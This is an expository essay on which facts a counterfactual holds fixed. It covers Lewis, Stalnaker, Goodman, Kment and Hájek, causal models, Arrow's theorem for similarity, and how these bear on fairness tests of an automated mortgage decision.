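# What to Hold Fixed in a Counterfactual: Vague Similarity and Value Judgments in Fairness Tests and Explanations

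## What a counterfactual holds fixed

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been the case had something been otherwise, such as "had the brakes worked, the car would have stopped". The antecedent ("had the brakes worked") states the supposed difference, and the consequent ("the car would have stopped") states what would have resulted. Courts use counterfactuals to decide who caused an injury, and historians use them to weigh one cause of a war against another. More recently, computer scientists have used them to test whether an automated decision discriminates and to explain such a decision to the person it affects. In all these uses, the speaker has to hold some facts fixed, that is, keep them as they actually are while supposing the antecedent true. The wording of the sentence rarely settles which facts to hold fixed, and two people who choose different ones can reach opposite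 answers without either being mistaken.

A counterfactual's antecedent need not be false, despite the name. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reasons that intensive farming in the Americas before Columbus would have left particular marks on the landscape, finds those marks, and concludes that the farming took place. In disputes about discrimination, though, all sides normally know that the antecedent is false.

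A standard illustration of the difficulty comes from W. V. Quine, who adapted it from Nelson Goodman. If Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answered that one may rightly say either, though not both together. Someone who holds fixed the weapons of the 1950s and puts a ruthless general in charge of them will conclude that he would have used the atom bomb. The answer is catapults if one instead holds fixed what Caesar knew about warfare, since those were the heavy weapons he understood. People who give different answers can agree about the American arsenal and Roman military training, so further research into either would not settle their disagreement. Lewis took the example to show that counterfactuals are vague, and that different conversations call for different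 ways of resolving the vagueness.

*Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger 2017) recounts Quine's view that a listener can only guess from the speaker's purpose which features of the real world to carry over into the imagined one. Quine concluded that counterfactuals have no place in a finished scientific theory. Rieger defends something close to this, but allows that an analysis of such statements may still matter a good deal in legal discussion. Most of the cases that follow come from legal discussion, where the purpose behind the question is often open to argument, unlike in the Caesar example.

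### Which truths may we reason from?

We still have to choose what to hold fixed even if we keep every truth that the antecedent does not contradict, and Goodman showed why. In his example, a dry, well-made match has plenty of air around it, but nobody strikes it and it does not light. If it is a law that any dry, well-made match lights when someone strikes it in air, then the law and the match's condition imply that it would have lit had someone struck it.

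But "the match did not light" is also true, and it is compatible with someone's striking the match. If we hold that fact fixed instead of the match's dryness, the same law leads to the conclusion that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. Chateaubriand (2011), restating Goodman's argument, observes that the facts support both conclusions equally if compatibility with the antecedent is the only test.

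The second conclusion is absurd because it relies on the premise that the match did not light, which would have been false if someone had struck the match. Goodman therefore required more than compatibility. A truth can serve as a premise only if it is cotenable with the antecedent, meaning that it is not the case that the truth would have been false if the antecedent had been true. This makes the test for a usable premise itself a counterfactual. To find out whether "the match did not light" is cotenable with striking the match, we have to know whether the match would have lit if someone had struck it, which is the question we started with.

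Lewis describes the same restriction as part of ordinary practice. When we reason from a supposition, we use what we know, except whatever would not be true under the supposition. If the supposition concerns the present, we feel free to use what we know of the past but are wary of using what we know of the future. People do this well enough when reasoning about matches. Goodman's rule does not explain how, because someone must already have a set of counterfactuals before the rule can help check them against one another.

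### Nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began from a suggestion by Frank Ramsey about how to decide whether to believe a conditional. Add the antecedent to your stock of beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the consequent is then true. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker put a possible world, a complete way things might have been, in place of the stock of beliefs. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in a world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. He wrote the conditional with the sign > and introduced a function f that takes an antecedent and a starting world and selects another world:

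A > B is true at world w if and only if B is true at f(A, w).

The function must select a world where A is true. If A is true at w, it must select w itself, since no other world resembles w as closely. Its selections for different antecedents must also fit together into one consistent order. If the antecedent is impossible, the function selects an "absurd world" where everything is true, which makes the conditional trivially true.

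Lewis published his own account in 1973. In the statement of it by Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), a counterfactual is true at w when some world where the antecedent and consequent both hold is more similar to w than any world where the antecedent holds and the consequent does not. With □→ for the counterfactual and ¬ for "not":

The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" (A □→ C) is true at a world w if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

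Here too a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. Both accounts rely on a similarity ordering, which ranks possible situations by how much they resemble the actual one. When there are only finitely many worlds to consider, a simpler formula is enough, which requires C to hold at every closest A-world. Lewis notes in a later paper, *Ordering Semantics*, that the rival theories share this formula.

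The match makes a convenient test, since four situations are enough.

| Situation | Does someone strike the match? | Is it dry? | Does it light? | Does the law about matches hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | no | yes | no | yes |
| w1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| w3 | yes | yes | no | no |

The counterfactual is "had someone struck the match, it would have lit". We set w0 aside, because nobody strikes the match there, and rank the other three worlds by how closely they resemble w0. Suppose we care most about keeping the law and next about keeping the match's prior condition. Then w1 comes first, w2 second and w3 last. On Stalnaker's account, the function selects w1, where the match lights, so the counterfactual is true. On Lewis's account, the counterfactual is true if some world where the match is struck and lights is nearer than every world where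 it is struck and doesn't light. Since w1 is nearer than both w2 and w3, the counterfactual is true on this account too.

A different ranking can make the counterfactual false. Leaving the law aside, w3 differs from the actual situation in one fact, the striking, while w1 and w2 each differ in two. Someone who only counts such differences will rank w3 nearest and call the counterfactual false. Someone else might rank w1 and w2 as equally near. On Lewis's account, that also makes the counterfactual false, because w1 is then no nearer than w2. Stalnaker's original theory rules out ties by requiring exactly one nearest world, but in later work he treated such cases as indeterminate.

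Quine gave a real example of a tie when he asked about the composers Bizet and Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French, or both Italian? Rieger reports that Lewis counts both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" as false, while Stalnaker counts both as indeterminate.

A resolution of vagueness is a way of making "similar" precise enough for a counterfactual to be true or false, and each ranking of w1, w2 and w3 is one. The match stays dry in the first evaluation only because we ranked w1 above w2. Goodman's question about cotenability is now a question about the ordering. Stalnaker acknowledged that his conditions on the function allow many functions. He called the problem of choosing among them the "pragmatic problem of counterfactuals", a problem about applying the logic that the logic does not solve. Lewis went further and proposed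 a ranking of kinds of similarity for ordinary contexts, with large violations of natural law counting most heavily against a world.

Most philosophers have accepted some version of the nearest-worlds approach for about fifty years. Hájek once did too, but now rejects it. On Stalnaker's original theory, if nobody tossed a fair coin, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true, and Hájek sees good reason not to accept either. He would replace nearness with conditional chance, the chance of the consequent given the antecedent. That may well be an improvement for coins, but we still have to choose what to hold fixed. Chances change as events unfold, so anyone who uses them has to pick a moment at which to take the chance, and that choice determines which stretch of history to hold fixed.

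### Structural causal models

People who build fairness tests mostly work with equations instead of possible worlds. They use structural causal models, whose standard form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The equations in such a model describe how each variable depends on its causes and on unexplained background factors. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) write the model as a triple (U, V, F). U contains the background factors, which come from outside the model and which the reasoner treats as given. V contains the variables the model is meant to explain, and F contains the equations.

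Suppose a teacher models how a student's exam mark M depends on hours of study H:

H = U_H

M = 40 + 5H + U_M

U_H stands for whatever determines how long a student studies, and U_M for everything else that affects the mark, such as sleep, earlier schooling and luck. Ana, a student, studied for four hours and scored 65. Calculating what she would have scored had she studied for six hours takes three steps.

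1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened. The first equation gives U_H = 4. The second gives 65 = 40 + 20 + U_M, so U_M = 5.
2. Intervene. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The teacher deletes the equation for H and writes H = 6 in its place.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed variable. M = 40 + 30 + 5 = 75.

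This procedure holds fixed the background factors inferred in the first step and every equation except the one that the intervention replaced. Ana therefore keeps the five marks that her hours of study do not account for. If U_M averages zero across students, the average mark after six hours is 70. Ana's would be 75 because the calculation includes her five extra marks, which makes the answer specific to her rather than to students in general.

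The causes of the changed variable also keep their actual values. When the teacher asks what would have been true if Ana's mark had been 80, the intervention replaces the second equation with M = 80 and leaves H at four. It does not raise her hours to the eight that a mark of 80 would normally suggest, or to the seven that would be enough for her.

A counterfactual depends on the equations as much as on the observations. Suppose a colleague thinks that students differ in how much they gain from each hour, and writes M = 40 + R × H, where R is a background factor that averages five. Ana's result now gives 65 = 40 + 4R, so R = 6.25, and she would have scored 77.5 with six hours of study. The colleague holds Ana's rate of learning fixed, whereas the teacher held her five extra marks fixed. Provided that neither U_M nor R varies with hours of study, the two models predict the same average mark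 for every number of hours, so we can't use a table of averages to choose between them.

### The common recipe, and Nora's mortgage

Kasirzadeh and Smart warn that the relation between nearest worlds and causal models is not straightforward, but they find the same abstract recipe in both. We determine which facts to keep fixed, vary the antecedent, and determine what difference that makes to the consequent. The similarity ordering determines what stays fixed with possible worlds, and the choice of variables and equations determines it with a causal model. The remaining steps are close to mechanical, as they were for the match and for Ana, so a dispute about the answer is very often a dispute about what to keep fixed. Rieger expects any theory of counterfactuals to face the same question of what to keep and what to let vary.

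Kasirzadeh and Smart illustrate this with Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 a year and applies for a mortgage. An automated system refuses her. They consider two counterfactuals. The first is that Nora would have received the loan if her income had been $60,000. The second is that the system would not have refused her if she had not been Latina. The first changes a number on a form, although even here someone has to decide whether her savings and debts stay the same. The second concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that law or morality forbids using as a basis for certain decisions, and its antecedent leaves much more to decide. Some of the questions below come from Kasirzadeh and Smart's checklist for designers, and others follow from the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis.

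- What is Nora instead? "Not Latina" covers white, Black, Asian and a good deal else, and a lender may not treat all of these alike. Kasirzadeh and Smart at one point give being white as an example of the alternative, and anyone who settles on that has already made a choice.
- What do the designers of the test take being Latina to consist in, and whom did they consult? Philosophers dispute what race is, and the answer affects what has to change along with it.
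- Does Nora herself differ, or only what the lender perceives? A different surname on the application is a much smaller supposition than a different life from birth.
- Which of her other characteristics stay the same? Designers commonly keep almost everything about the person, and Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what justifies that and what it means socially. A designer may reply that whatever does not causally depend on race should stay constant, but then has to explain how anyone knows what does not depend on it.
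- What drops out when a single variable in a model stands for Nora's race?
- Would the answer survive a switch from nearest worlds to a causal model?
- Could the choice itself do harm, for instance by undermining the case for affirmative action?

What we assume about Nora's other characteristics can by itself determine whether the second counterfactual is true. Suppose the system approves everyone who earns at least $60,000, refuses everyone else, and receives no information about race. If we hold Nora's income at $40,000, the system would have refused her whatever her race, and the counterfactual is false. But suppose she would have earned $60,000 without the obstacles that Latina women meet in school and at work. If we let her income change along with her race, the system would have approved her, and the counterfactual is true. Two people can agree about the lending rule, Nora's salary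 and how much those obstacles reduced her income, and still disagree about the counterfactual, just as two people who agree about Caesar and Korea can disagree about whether he would have used catapults.

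## Why similarity does not settle what to hold fixed

On the nearest-worlds accounts, a similarity ordering determines what stays fixed. Bennett (1984) recalls in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that Lewis started, in his 1973 book, with the everyday notion of overall similarity that people apply to faces, houses and towns. If that notion were precise enough, we could decide whether to hold Nora's income fixed just by finding the world most like ours in which she is not Latina and checking how much she earns there.

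### Resemblance and Nixon's button

In a 1970 essay quoted by Hájek, Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Anyone judging how alike two things are overall has to choose which properties matter and how much each one matters, and Goodman observed that both choices can change from one moment to the next. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator notices the bags' shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each will group the bags differently, and inspecting the bags more closely would not show that any one grouping was correct.

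Similarity can give the wrong answer even where people agree about it. Hájek uses an example to show that the most similar way for something to happen may not be the most probable. Suppose that after a long journey you arrive one minute early for an appointment, and we ask whether you would have been on time if you had got lost. The smallest change to your actual journey in which you get lost is a brief wrong turn that delays you by less than a minute, so in the most similar world where you get lost, you are still on time. But suppose the route had one easily missed turning, and missing it meant a long delay. Then the most likely way of getting lost would have made you late, and most people would reject the claim that you would have been on time.

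Kit Fine raised a more famous objection in a 1975 review of Lewis's book. His example is "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", which is true if we assume the button worked. A world in which Nixon presses the button and the mechanism fails is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. If resemblance decides which world is nearest, the mechanism fails in the nearest world, and the statement is false. Bennett had found the same objection independently.

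Lewis agreed that the statement was true and that a nuclear war would make two worlds seem far less alike. But he replied that the ordering of worlds we use to evaluate a counterfactual need not match our explicit judgments of similarity. For example, we can sensibly say that the world would be very different if Nixon had pressed the button, but not very different if he had pressed it and the wire had failed. Every world where he presses the button and the wire fails is also a world where he presses the button, so the nearest world where he presses it must be at least as near as any of those. If nearness were the same as explicit similarity, the two claims could not both be true. Lewis therefore proposed starting from counterfactuals we are sure are true and looking for an ordering that makes them true.

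### Lewis's four priorities

To find the ordering, Lewis imagined a world where Nixon never presses the button, the launch system is in perfect order and the laws of nature are deterministic. By "deterministic" he meant that any two worlds that obey the laws perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike for any stretch of time. So a world where Nixon does press the button must either differ from the first world throughout the past or break one of its laws somewhere. Lewis called such a breach a miracle. He compared four candidates for the closest world where Nixon presses the button, which we can call War, Other Past, Dead Wire and Cover-up.

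| World | Breaches of actual law | Exact match with actual history | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | one small breach shortly before Nixon presses the button | all of the past until that breach | nuclear war |
| Other Past | none | none | whatever the different past leads to |
| Dead Wire | the same small breach, and another that stops the signal | all of the past until the first breach | no war, but traces remain |
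| Cover-up | the small breach, then a huge one that removes every trace | everything except a short interval | no war and no traces |

The small breach might be a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. The traces in Dead Wire include his fingerprint on the button, a slightly warmer wire, and light already on its way into space. Removing all of them takes many different violations of the laws of nature in many places, so Cover-up requires a large miracle.

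Fine's counterfactual is true only if War is nearer than the other three. Lewis got that result with the following priorities, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid large breaches of law that involve many different kinds of violation.
2. Make the exact match with actual history cover as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid small, local breaches of law too.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in matters of great concern to us.

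Cover-up loses at the first step and Other Past at the second. War and Dead Wire tie on both steps because neither contains a large breach and they match actual history over the same stretch. Dead Wire then loses to War at the third step because it contains an extra breach. Its later history is far more like the actual world's, since its cities are still standing, but this is only an approximate match, which comes too late in the order to change the result.

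The ordering gives the right result for the Nixon statement because Lewis chose it to do so. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but an ordering fitted to cases on which everyone agrees gives us little reason to accept its result where people disagree. Other orderings may fit those cases too. Bennett pointed out that we could also make the Nixon statement true by banning miracles altogether, so that the nearest worlds always obey the actual laws and differ from ours at every earlier time. Lewis replied that we know far too little to work out what such different pasts would contain, an observation he credited to an earlier article by Bennett. Bennett later criticised his own proposal as well.

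### The standard resolution and backtracking

When we suppose a change in the present, we usually leave the past alone until shortly before the change and let the future vary. Lewis's "standard resolution of vagueness" makes similarity precise in a way that produces this pattern. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help him.

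The second argument uses backtracking, which means supposing that the past was different so that the antecedent could be true. It is a mistake on the standard resolution, where the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. But Lewis did not think backtracking is always wrong. When someone offers such an argument, cooperative listeners switch to a resolution that gives it a chance of being right, then soon return to the standard one.

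Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, takes a similar case from Frank Jackson. A man called Frank is on the tenth floor of a building with no safety net outside. We say that he would be badly hurt if he jumped. Frank replies that he is sensible and would never jump without a net, so if he jumped there would be a net and he would be fine. Kment thinks that each statement can be true in the right context, and that ours is the default. This is harmless among friends, but the parties to a discrimination complaint rarely cooperate, and neither has a reason to adopt the resolution on which the other side's argument depends. Lewis describes how people shift between resolutions, but he gives no way to choose between them when people refuse to shift.

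The standard resolution also needs an antecedent about a particular time, because it holds history fixed until shortly before that time. Lewis knew that many antecedents, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", are not about a particular time. "Had Nora not been Latina" is not either. If we date the change to the day she applies for the mortgage, we hold fixed her whole life up to then, including whatever being Latina contributed to it. If we date it to her birth, we hold fixed her parents' lives up to then and almost nothing of her own.

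### Approximate match in social cases

The fourth priority matters much more for Nora than it did for Nixon. If we date the change to her birth, the two histories never match exactly again, for the same reason that Dead Wire never matches the actual world again. If she earns $40,000 in both, that is an approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing. The same is true of her qualifications, job and neighbourhood, which the designer of a fairness test tends to keep constant. So a designer who keeps them constant can't appeal to Lewis's priorities for support. A critic can't use the priorities to get a better figure either, because under them Nora's income would be whatever the laws of nature produce from a different birth, and nobody can calculate that.

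Lewis was unsure whether approximate match should have little weight or none. Different examples seemed to him to come out differently, and he wrote that he would like to know why. Kment has an explanation, which he develops through two stories about a fair coin. In the first, a man called Bugsy has two machines that toss coins at random. He uses machine A and the coin lands heads. Would it still have landed heads if he had used machine B? Most of the people Kment asked did not think so. In the second story, Bugsy starts a machine and offers you a bet on heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted, although your answer would have slightly disturbed the air inside the machine, so that the match with the actual toss is again only approximate. (Kment stipulates that the disturbance has no effect on the coin.)

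Both stories have the same outcome, but its causal history is the same in the actual and supposed situations only in the second story. Kment concludes that a fact shared by two worlds brings them closer only if the same causes produced it in both.

Kment argues that this holds for exact match too, which would make Lewis's second priority wrong. In his example, a sealed box conducts a lottery. A random device inside sends a signal to one of two other devices, B or C, and whichever receives it picks the winner at random. The signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. If the signal had gone to C and ticket 17 had still won, the rest of history outside the box would have been exactly as it actually was. Lewis's second priority therefore implies that ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C, but almost nobody Kment asked believed that.

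By this principle, Nora's $40,000 income counts as a similarity only if it came about in the same way in both worlds. If the obstacles that Latina women meet at school and at work helped keep her income down, then it came about differently in a world where she earns $40,000 without them, and the matching income does not make that world closer to the actual one. The principle is more useful than resemblance because we can look for evidence about what produced her income. But Kment offers it for the default reading of counterfactuals and accepts that other contexts call for other readings. A bank that wants to know whether its system treats people with equal incomes equally has a reason to keep her income at $40,000, whatever produced it.

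### Adding up similarities

Lewis ranked only four respects of similarity. To compare possible versions of Nora's life, we might have to combine her income, schooling, neighbourhood and much else into one ordering. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, and Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that there is no satisfactory way to do this if all we have is a ranking for each respect. They rely on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining many people's preferences into one collective preference. In their arguments, respects of similarity replace the people, and possible worlds replace the options they rank.

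Suppose Nora is not Latina in any of three worlds, a, b and c, and we rank these worlds by how closely they resemble the actual world in three respects.

| Respect | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income | a | b | c |
| 2. Schooling | b | c | a |
| 3. Neighbourhood | c | a | b |

Ranking the worlds by which is nearer in the majority of respects seems natural, but it leaves no nearest world in which to look up the bank's decision. World a is nearer than b in income and neighbourhood, b is nearer than c in income and schooling, and c is nearer than a in schooling and neighbourhood. So a ranks ahead of b, b ahead of c, and c ahead of a.

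Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble is not peculiar to majorities. Kroedel and Huber state four conditions that a reasonable method of combining rankings should meet:

- **Weak Pareto principle.** If one world is nearer than another in every respect, it is nearer overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of two worlds depends only on how each respect ranks those two, and not on where any other world comes.
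- **Unrestricted domain.** The method produces an overall ordering for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single respect always prevails over all the others.

With three or more worlds, no method meets all four conditions. Majority rule fails the third because it ranks the worlds in the table above in a circle, which is not an ordering.

We could instead award two points for first place, one for second and none for third. All three worlds in the table then score three points. Suppose we learn that c is nearer than b in income, so that the first row becomes a, c, b. World a still scores three but b drops to two, which makes a nearer than b overall. The order of a and b has not changed in any row, so the points method fails the independence condition.

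Ranking the respects by importance and using the less important ones only to break ties avoids both problems, but it makes the most important respect a dictator, which decides every comparison unless there is a tie. Lewis's list, on its most natural reading, ranks respects this way, because a world with a large miracle counts as less similar than a world without one, however similar it is otherwise. Kroedel and Huber illustrate what is wrong with a dictator by comparing people. If noses were the dictator, anyone whose nose resembled Caesar's more than Pompey's nose did would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey was. Kroedel and Huber doubt that Lewis meant to rule out trade-offs in general, since he wrote in his book that seeking too much similarity in one respect produces excessive differences in another.

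Their own solution is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking function gives each world a whole number, with zero for the nearest worlds and higher numbers for worlds further away. Each respect has its own function, and the overall function is a weighted sum:

r(w) = m₁r₁(w) + … + mₙrₙ(w) − MIN

Here r₁(w) is the distance of world w from the actual world in the first respect, m₁ is the weight of that respect, and so on. Subtracting MIN, the smallest of the weighted sums, ensures that at least one world gets zero.

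Kroedel and Huber apply this to a university department that hires based only on publications. Alice gets the job. Who would have received the offer if she had declined?

| | Alice | Brenda | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 1 book, 40 articles | no book, 40 articles | 1 book, no articles |
| Second scenario | 1 book, 2 articles | no book, 2 articles | 1 book, no articles |

Brenda would have gotten the offer in the first scenario, and Charlotte in the second. Rankings cannot give both answers without violating the independence condition, because in both scenarios Charlotte is nearer to Alice in books and Brenda is nearer in articles. Numerical distances can give both, if each article counts as one and each book as m. The world where Brenda gets the offer is then at distance m in both scenarios, while the world where Charlotte gets it is at distance 40 in the first and 2 in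 the second. Any whole number m from 3 to 39 gives the right answer in both scenarios.

So the theorem does not rule out a similarity ordering if we know how much one respect is worth in terms of another. Morreau doubts that we usually do. He showed that measuring each respect on its own scale is not enough if the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, since we can stretch and shift any two numbers into any other two in the same order. The scales also need an exchange rate, and in general he finds none. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to yours would their temperature have to come to make up for it? Kroedel and Huber answer that this is ordinary vagueness. One degree would clearly not make up for a hundred kilograms, and we would not be so sure of that if there were no exchange rate at all.

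Kroedel and Huber seem right about the extremes, but disputes tend to arise in the cases between them. Suppose that Alice and Brenda each had ten articles. If a book is worth five articles, Brenda would have received the offer, and if it is worth fifteen, Charlotte would have. Here we could ask the department, whose standards set the weight. But when we compare versions of Nora's life, no institution's standards set how many dollars of income are worth a year of schooling, so whoever runs the comparison has to supply the weights.

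### Chances instead of similarity

Hájek thinks that better weights would not help, because any account that looks only at the nearest worlds ignores others that might well have come about. Suppose he did not click his fingers at any time last year, up to and including the final midnight. By Lewis's second priority, exact match with actual history should last as long as possible, so if Hájek had clicked his fingers at some time last year, he would have done it at that midnight. So would everyone else who did not click their fingers last year. But the antecedent gives no reason to prefer midnight to an afternoon in March.

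He states his own account, in terms of conditional chance, as follows:

A □→ C is true if and only if chₜ(C | A) = 1

The time t is a "fork time", shortly but not too shortly before the time the antecedent concerns, when things could still have gone either way. If the chance is less than one, the plain "would" statement is false, but we can still say how probable the consequent would have been. For example, if someone had tossed a fair coin, there would have been a 50% chance of heads.

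This standard is so demanding that it makes "If I had released the cup, it would have fallen" false, because there was a tiny chance that someone would catch it. Hájek accepts that most counterfactuals we utter are false, but suggests that many are close enough to the truth for everyday purposes. Hannes Leitgeb requires only a very high chance of the outcome, with context determining how high.

For Nora, the chances depend on what we condition on and when. Suppose again that the system looks only at whether income reaches $60,000. If the antecedent is that the bank perceived her as not Latina, the fork comes shortly before she applies. Her income is already $40,000, so the chance of approval is zero. If the antecedent is about Nora herself, the fork has to come before her birth, because after that there was no real chance of her not being Latina. Suppose that, at that point, a daughter who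 was not Latina had a 40% chance of earning at least $60,000 by Nora's age. The chance of approval is then 40%, and it might be 45% if we condition on her being white.

Using chances therefore still requires a choice about what to hold fixed, but at a different point. One clear advantage is that Nora can see from a figure of 40% how open the question is, whereas a nearest world would have given her only a yes or no.

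### Vagueness, context and loose antecedents

Lewis used "vagueness" for nearly everything that leaves a counterfactual without a definite answer. It helps to separate three problems, because they have different remedies.

The answer to the question about Frank's jump depends on context. It is clear once we know whether the speakers are discussing the height of the window or Frank's good sense, so we can settle it by stating the purpose of the question. The exchange rate between books and articles is vague in the stricter sense, because everyone may agree on the purpose and still find no sharp line between too few articles and enough. In that case we can stipulate a figure, or try a range of figures and see whether the answer changes.

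The finger-clicking example has a different problem, which is that its antecedent is underspecified. The antecedent can come true in many ways, and nothing in it favours any one of them. Hájek's other example is "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Most people he asked call this false, even if Rome is much more likely, because the antecedent also covers Baghdad. The remedy is to make the antecedent more specific. "Had Nora not been Latina" has all three problems, and replacing "not Latina" with "white" only partly fixes the underspecification.

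Stalnaker's later work offers a way to reason when several resolutions remain. In 1981 he adopted a method called supervaluation, which evaluates a statement under every admissible resolution. A counterfactual is determinately true if it is true under all of them, determinately false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose that three resolutions are admissible for Nora:

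| What we let change with her race | Her income | The system's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $40,000 | refuses |
| Obstacles at work | $52,000 | refuses |
| Obstacles at school and at work | $60,000 | approves |

"She would have earned at least $40,000" is determinately true. "The system would have approved her" and "the system would have refused her" are both indeterminate, but "the system would have either approved or refused her" is determinately true, because one or the other happens in every row.

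If none of the three cases is nearer than the others, Lewis would treat them as ties and call both statements about the decision false. But even Lewis conceded, as Mandelkern (2019) notes in *Talking about worlds*, that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, describe the linguistic evidence behind this, which is that denying that something would have happened seems to amount to saying that it would not have happened. An investigator who calls "Nora would have been approved" false will therefore sound as if she had found that Nora would have been refused, a misunderstanding she can avoid by calling the statement indeterminate.

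The verdict still depends on which resolutions we admit. If we remove the last row, it is determinately true that the system would have refused her, and if we keep only that row, it is determinately true that the system would have approved her. If evidence showed that obstacles at work cost Nora $5,000 rather than $12,000, we would correct the middle row, but we could not use that evidence to decide whether a bank should be held responsible for what happened at her school.

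## Telling factual judgments from value judgments in the choice

Choosing what to hold fixed involves both factual and value judgments. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether two people who agreed on every fact would still hold different things fixed. If agreeing on the facts would end their disagreement, it is factual and they should look for evidence; otherwise it is about values, and more evidence won't resolve it.

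"Every fact" has to include causal facts, such as how much schooling raises income, and facts about rules, such as what a contract requires. Whether a rule is good is a separate question.

People can agree on every fact and still differ for reasons unrelated to values, so the test also needs a follow-up question about whether they need a single answer. If one person imagines Caesar with the atom bomb and another imagines him with catapults, each can accept the other's answer as correct for a different question. When people agree on the facts and need a single answer but still can't agree on what to hold fixed, they probably disagree about values.

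### Who killed the plants?

Suppose a homeowner goes away in July and the plants on her front steps die. Her gardener did not water them, and neither did a man who walked past every day. The plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the passer-by had. Each counterfactual holds the other person's inaction fixed, and nothing about how water keeps plants alive favours one over the other. Yet almost everyone would say that only the gardener's failure killed the plants.

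In an abstract on PhilArchive, Bram Vaassen (2023) describes the dilemma that such cases pose for theories of causation. A theory that counts absences as causes seems too permissive because it includes the passer-by's inaction, but a theory that excludes absences seems too restrictive because it also rules out the gardener's. An increasingly popular solution is that norms affect which absences count as causes.

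Under the sorting test, the homeowner and the gardener have a factual disagreement if they dispute whether the plants died of thirst or of a fungus, or whether the contract covered July, because evidence could settle either point. But they might agree that the plants died of thirst, that the contract covered July, and that the homeowner had not paid the gardener since April. The homeowner takes the missed payments as given and asks what would have happened if the gardener had done the work. The gardener thinks it reasonable to refuse unpaid work and asks what would have happened if the homeowner had paid. They can agree on both answers and still disagree about whose failure killed the plants. Saying that they asked different questions doesn't settle this, because one of them has to pay for new plants.

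In *Cause and Context*, Kaiserman (2016) describes a similar dispute. A company's managers give themselves a large pay rise just as its workers begin an unannounced strike, and the company goes bankrupt. It would have survived either one alone. A manager says the strike caused the bankruptcy, and a worker says the pay rise did. Kaiserman thinks they really disagree about the cause, because they disagree about which action was morally required. Their values determine which counterfactual each person considers, but don't change whether any counterfactual is true.

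### Professor Smith and the pens

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how far ordinary causal judgments depend on norms. The best-known experiment is by Knobe and Fraser, and *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) builds its account on it. Participants read a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One Monday morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and no pens are left.

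Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Professors in the story routinely take pens, so Smith did nothing unusual, but unlike the assistant, he broke a rule.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the result by the alternatives that people consider. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine what would have happened if something more normal had occurred, but they seldom imagine a normal event replaced by an abnormal one. Participants could have worked out that a pen would have been left if the assistant had not taken one, but that alternative seemed less relevant to them. Hitchcock and Knobe are explaining which counterfactuals people think are worth considering, and they expressly set aside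 what makes a counterfactual true.

They count an event as abnormal if it is rare or if it breaks a rule, and suggest that people combine the two into a single judgment. For rarity, they cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a Mr Jones who dies in a traffic accident on his way home. When completing a sentence that began "if only", participants who read that he had left work early tended to wish he had left at the regular time, while those who read that he had taken an unusual route tended to wish he had taken his regular one.

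Hitchcock and Knobe also defend the habit as useful. In their example, a journal reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times per page. A more ordinary reviewer would not have rejected it on that ground, and this reviewer would not have either if the paper had contained almost no "and"s. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the first suggests a useful strategy for the next paper.

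Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people to address the objection that participants were simply blaming Professor Smith. It used two stories in which something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the result. In one, a doctor and a pharmacist both have to approve a drug for a patient with kidney problems. The doctor approves it against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery at once, when only the black wire is supposed to.

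| Story | Average rating for the factor that violated a norm | Average rating for the factor that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pens (earlier experiment) | Professor Smith: 5.2 | assistant: 2.8 |
| Drug | doctor: 3.9 | pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Machine | red wire: 4.9 | black wire: 2.7 |

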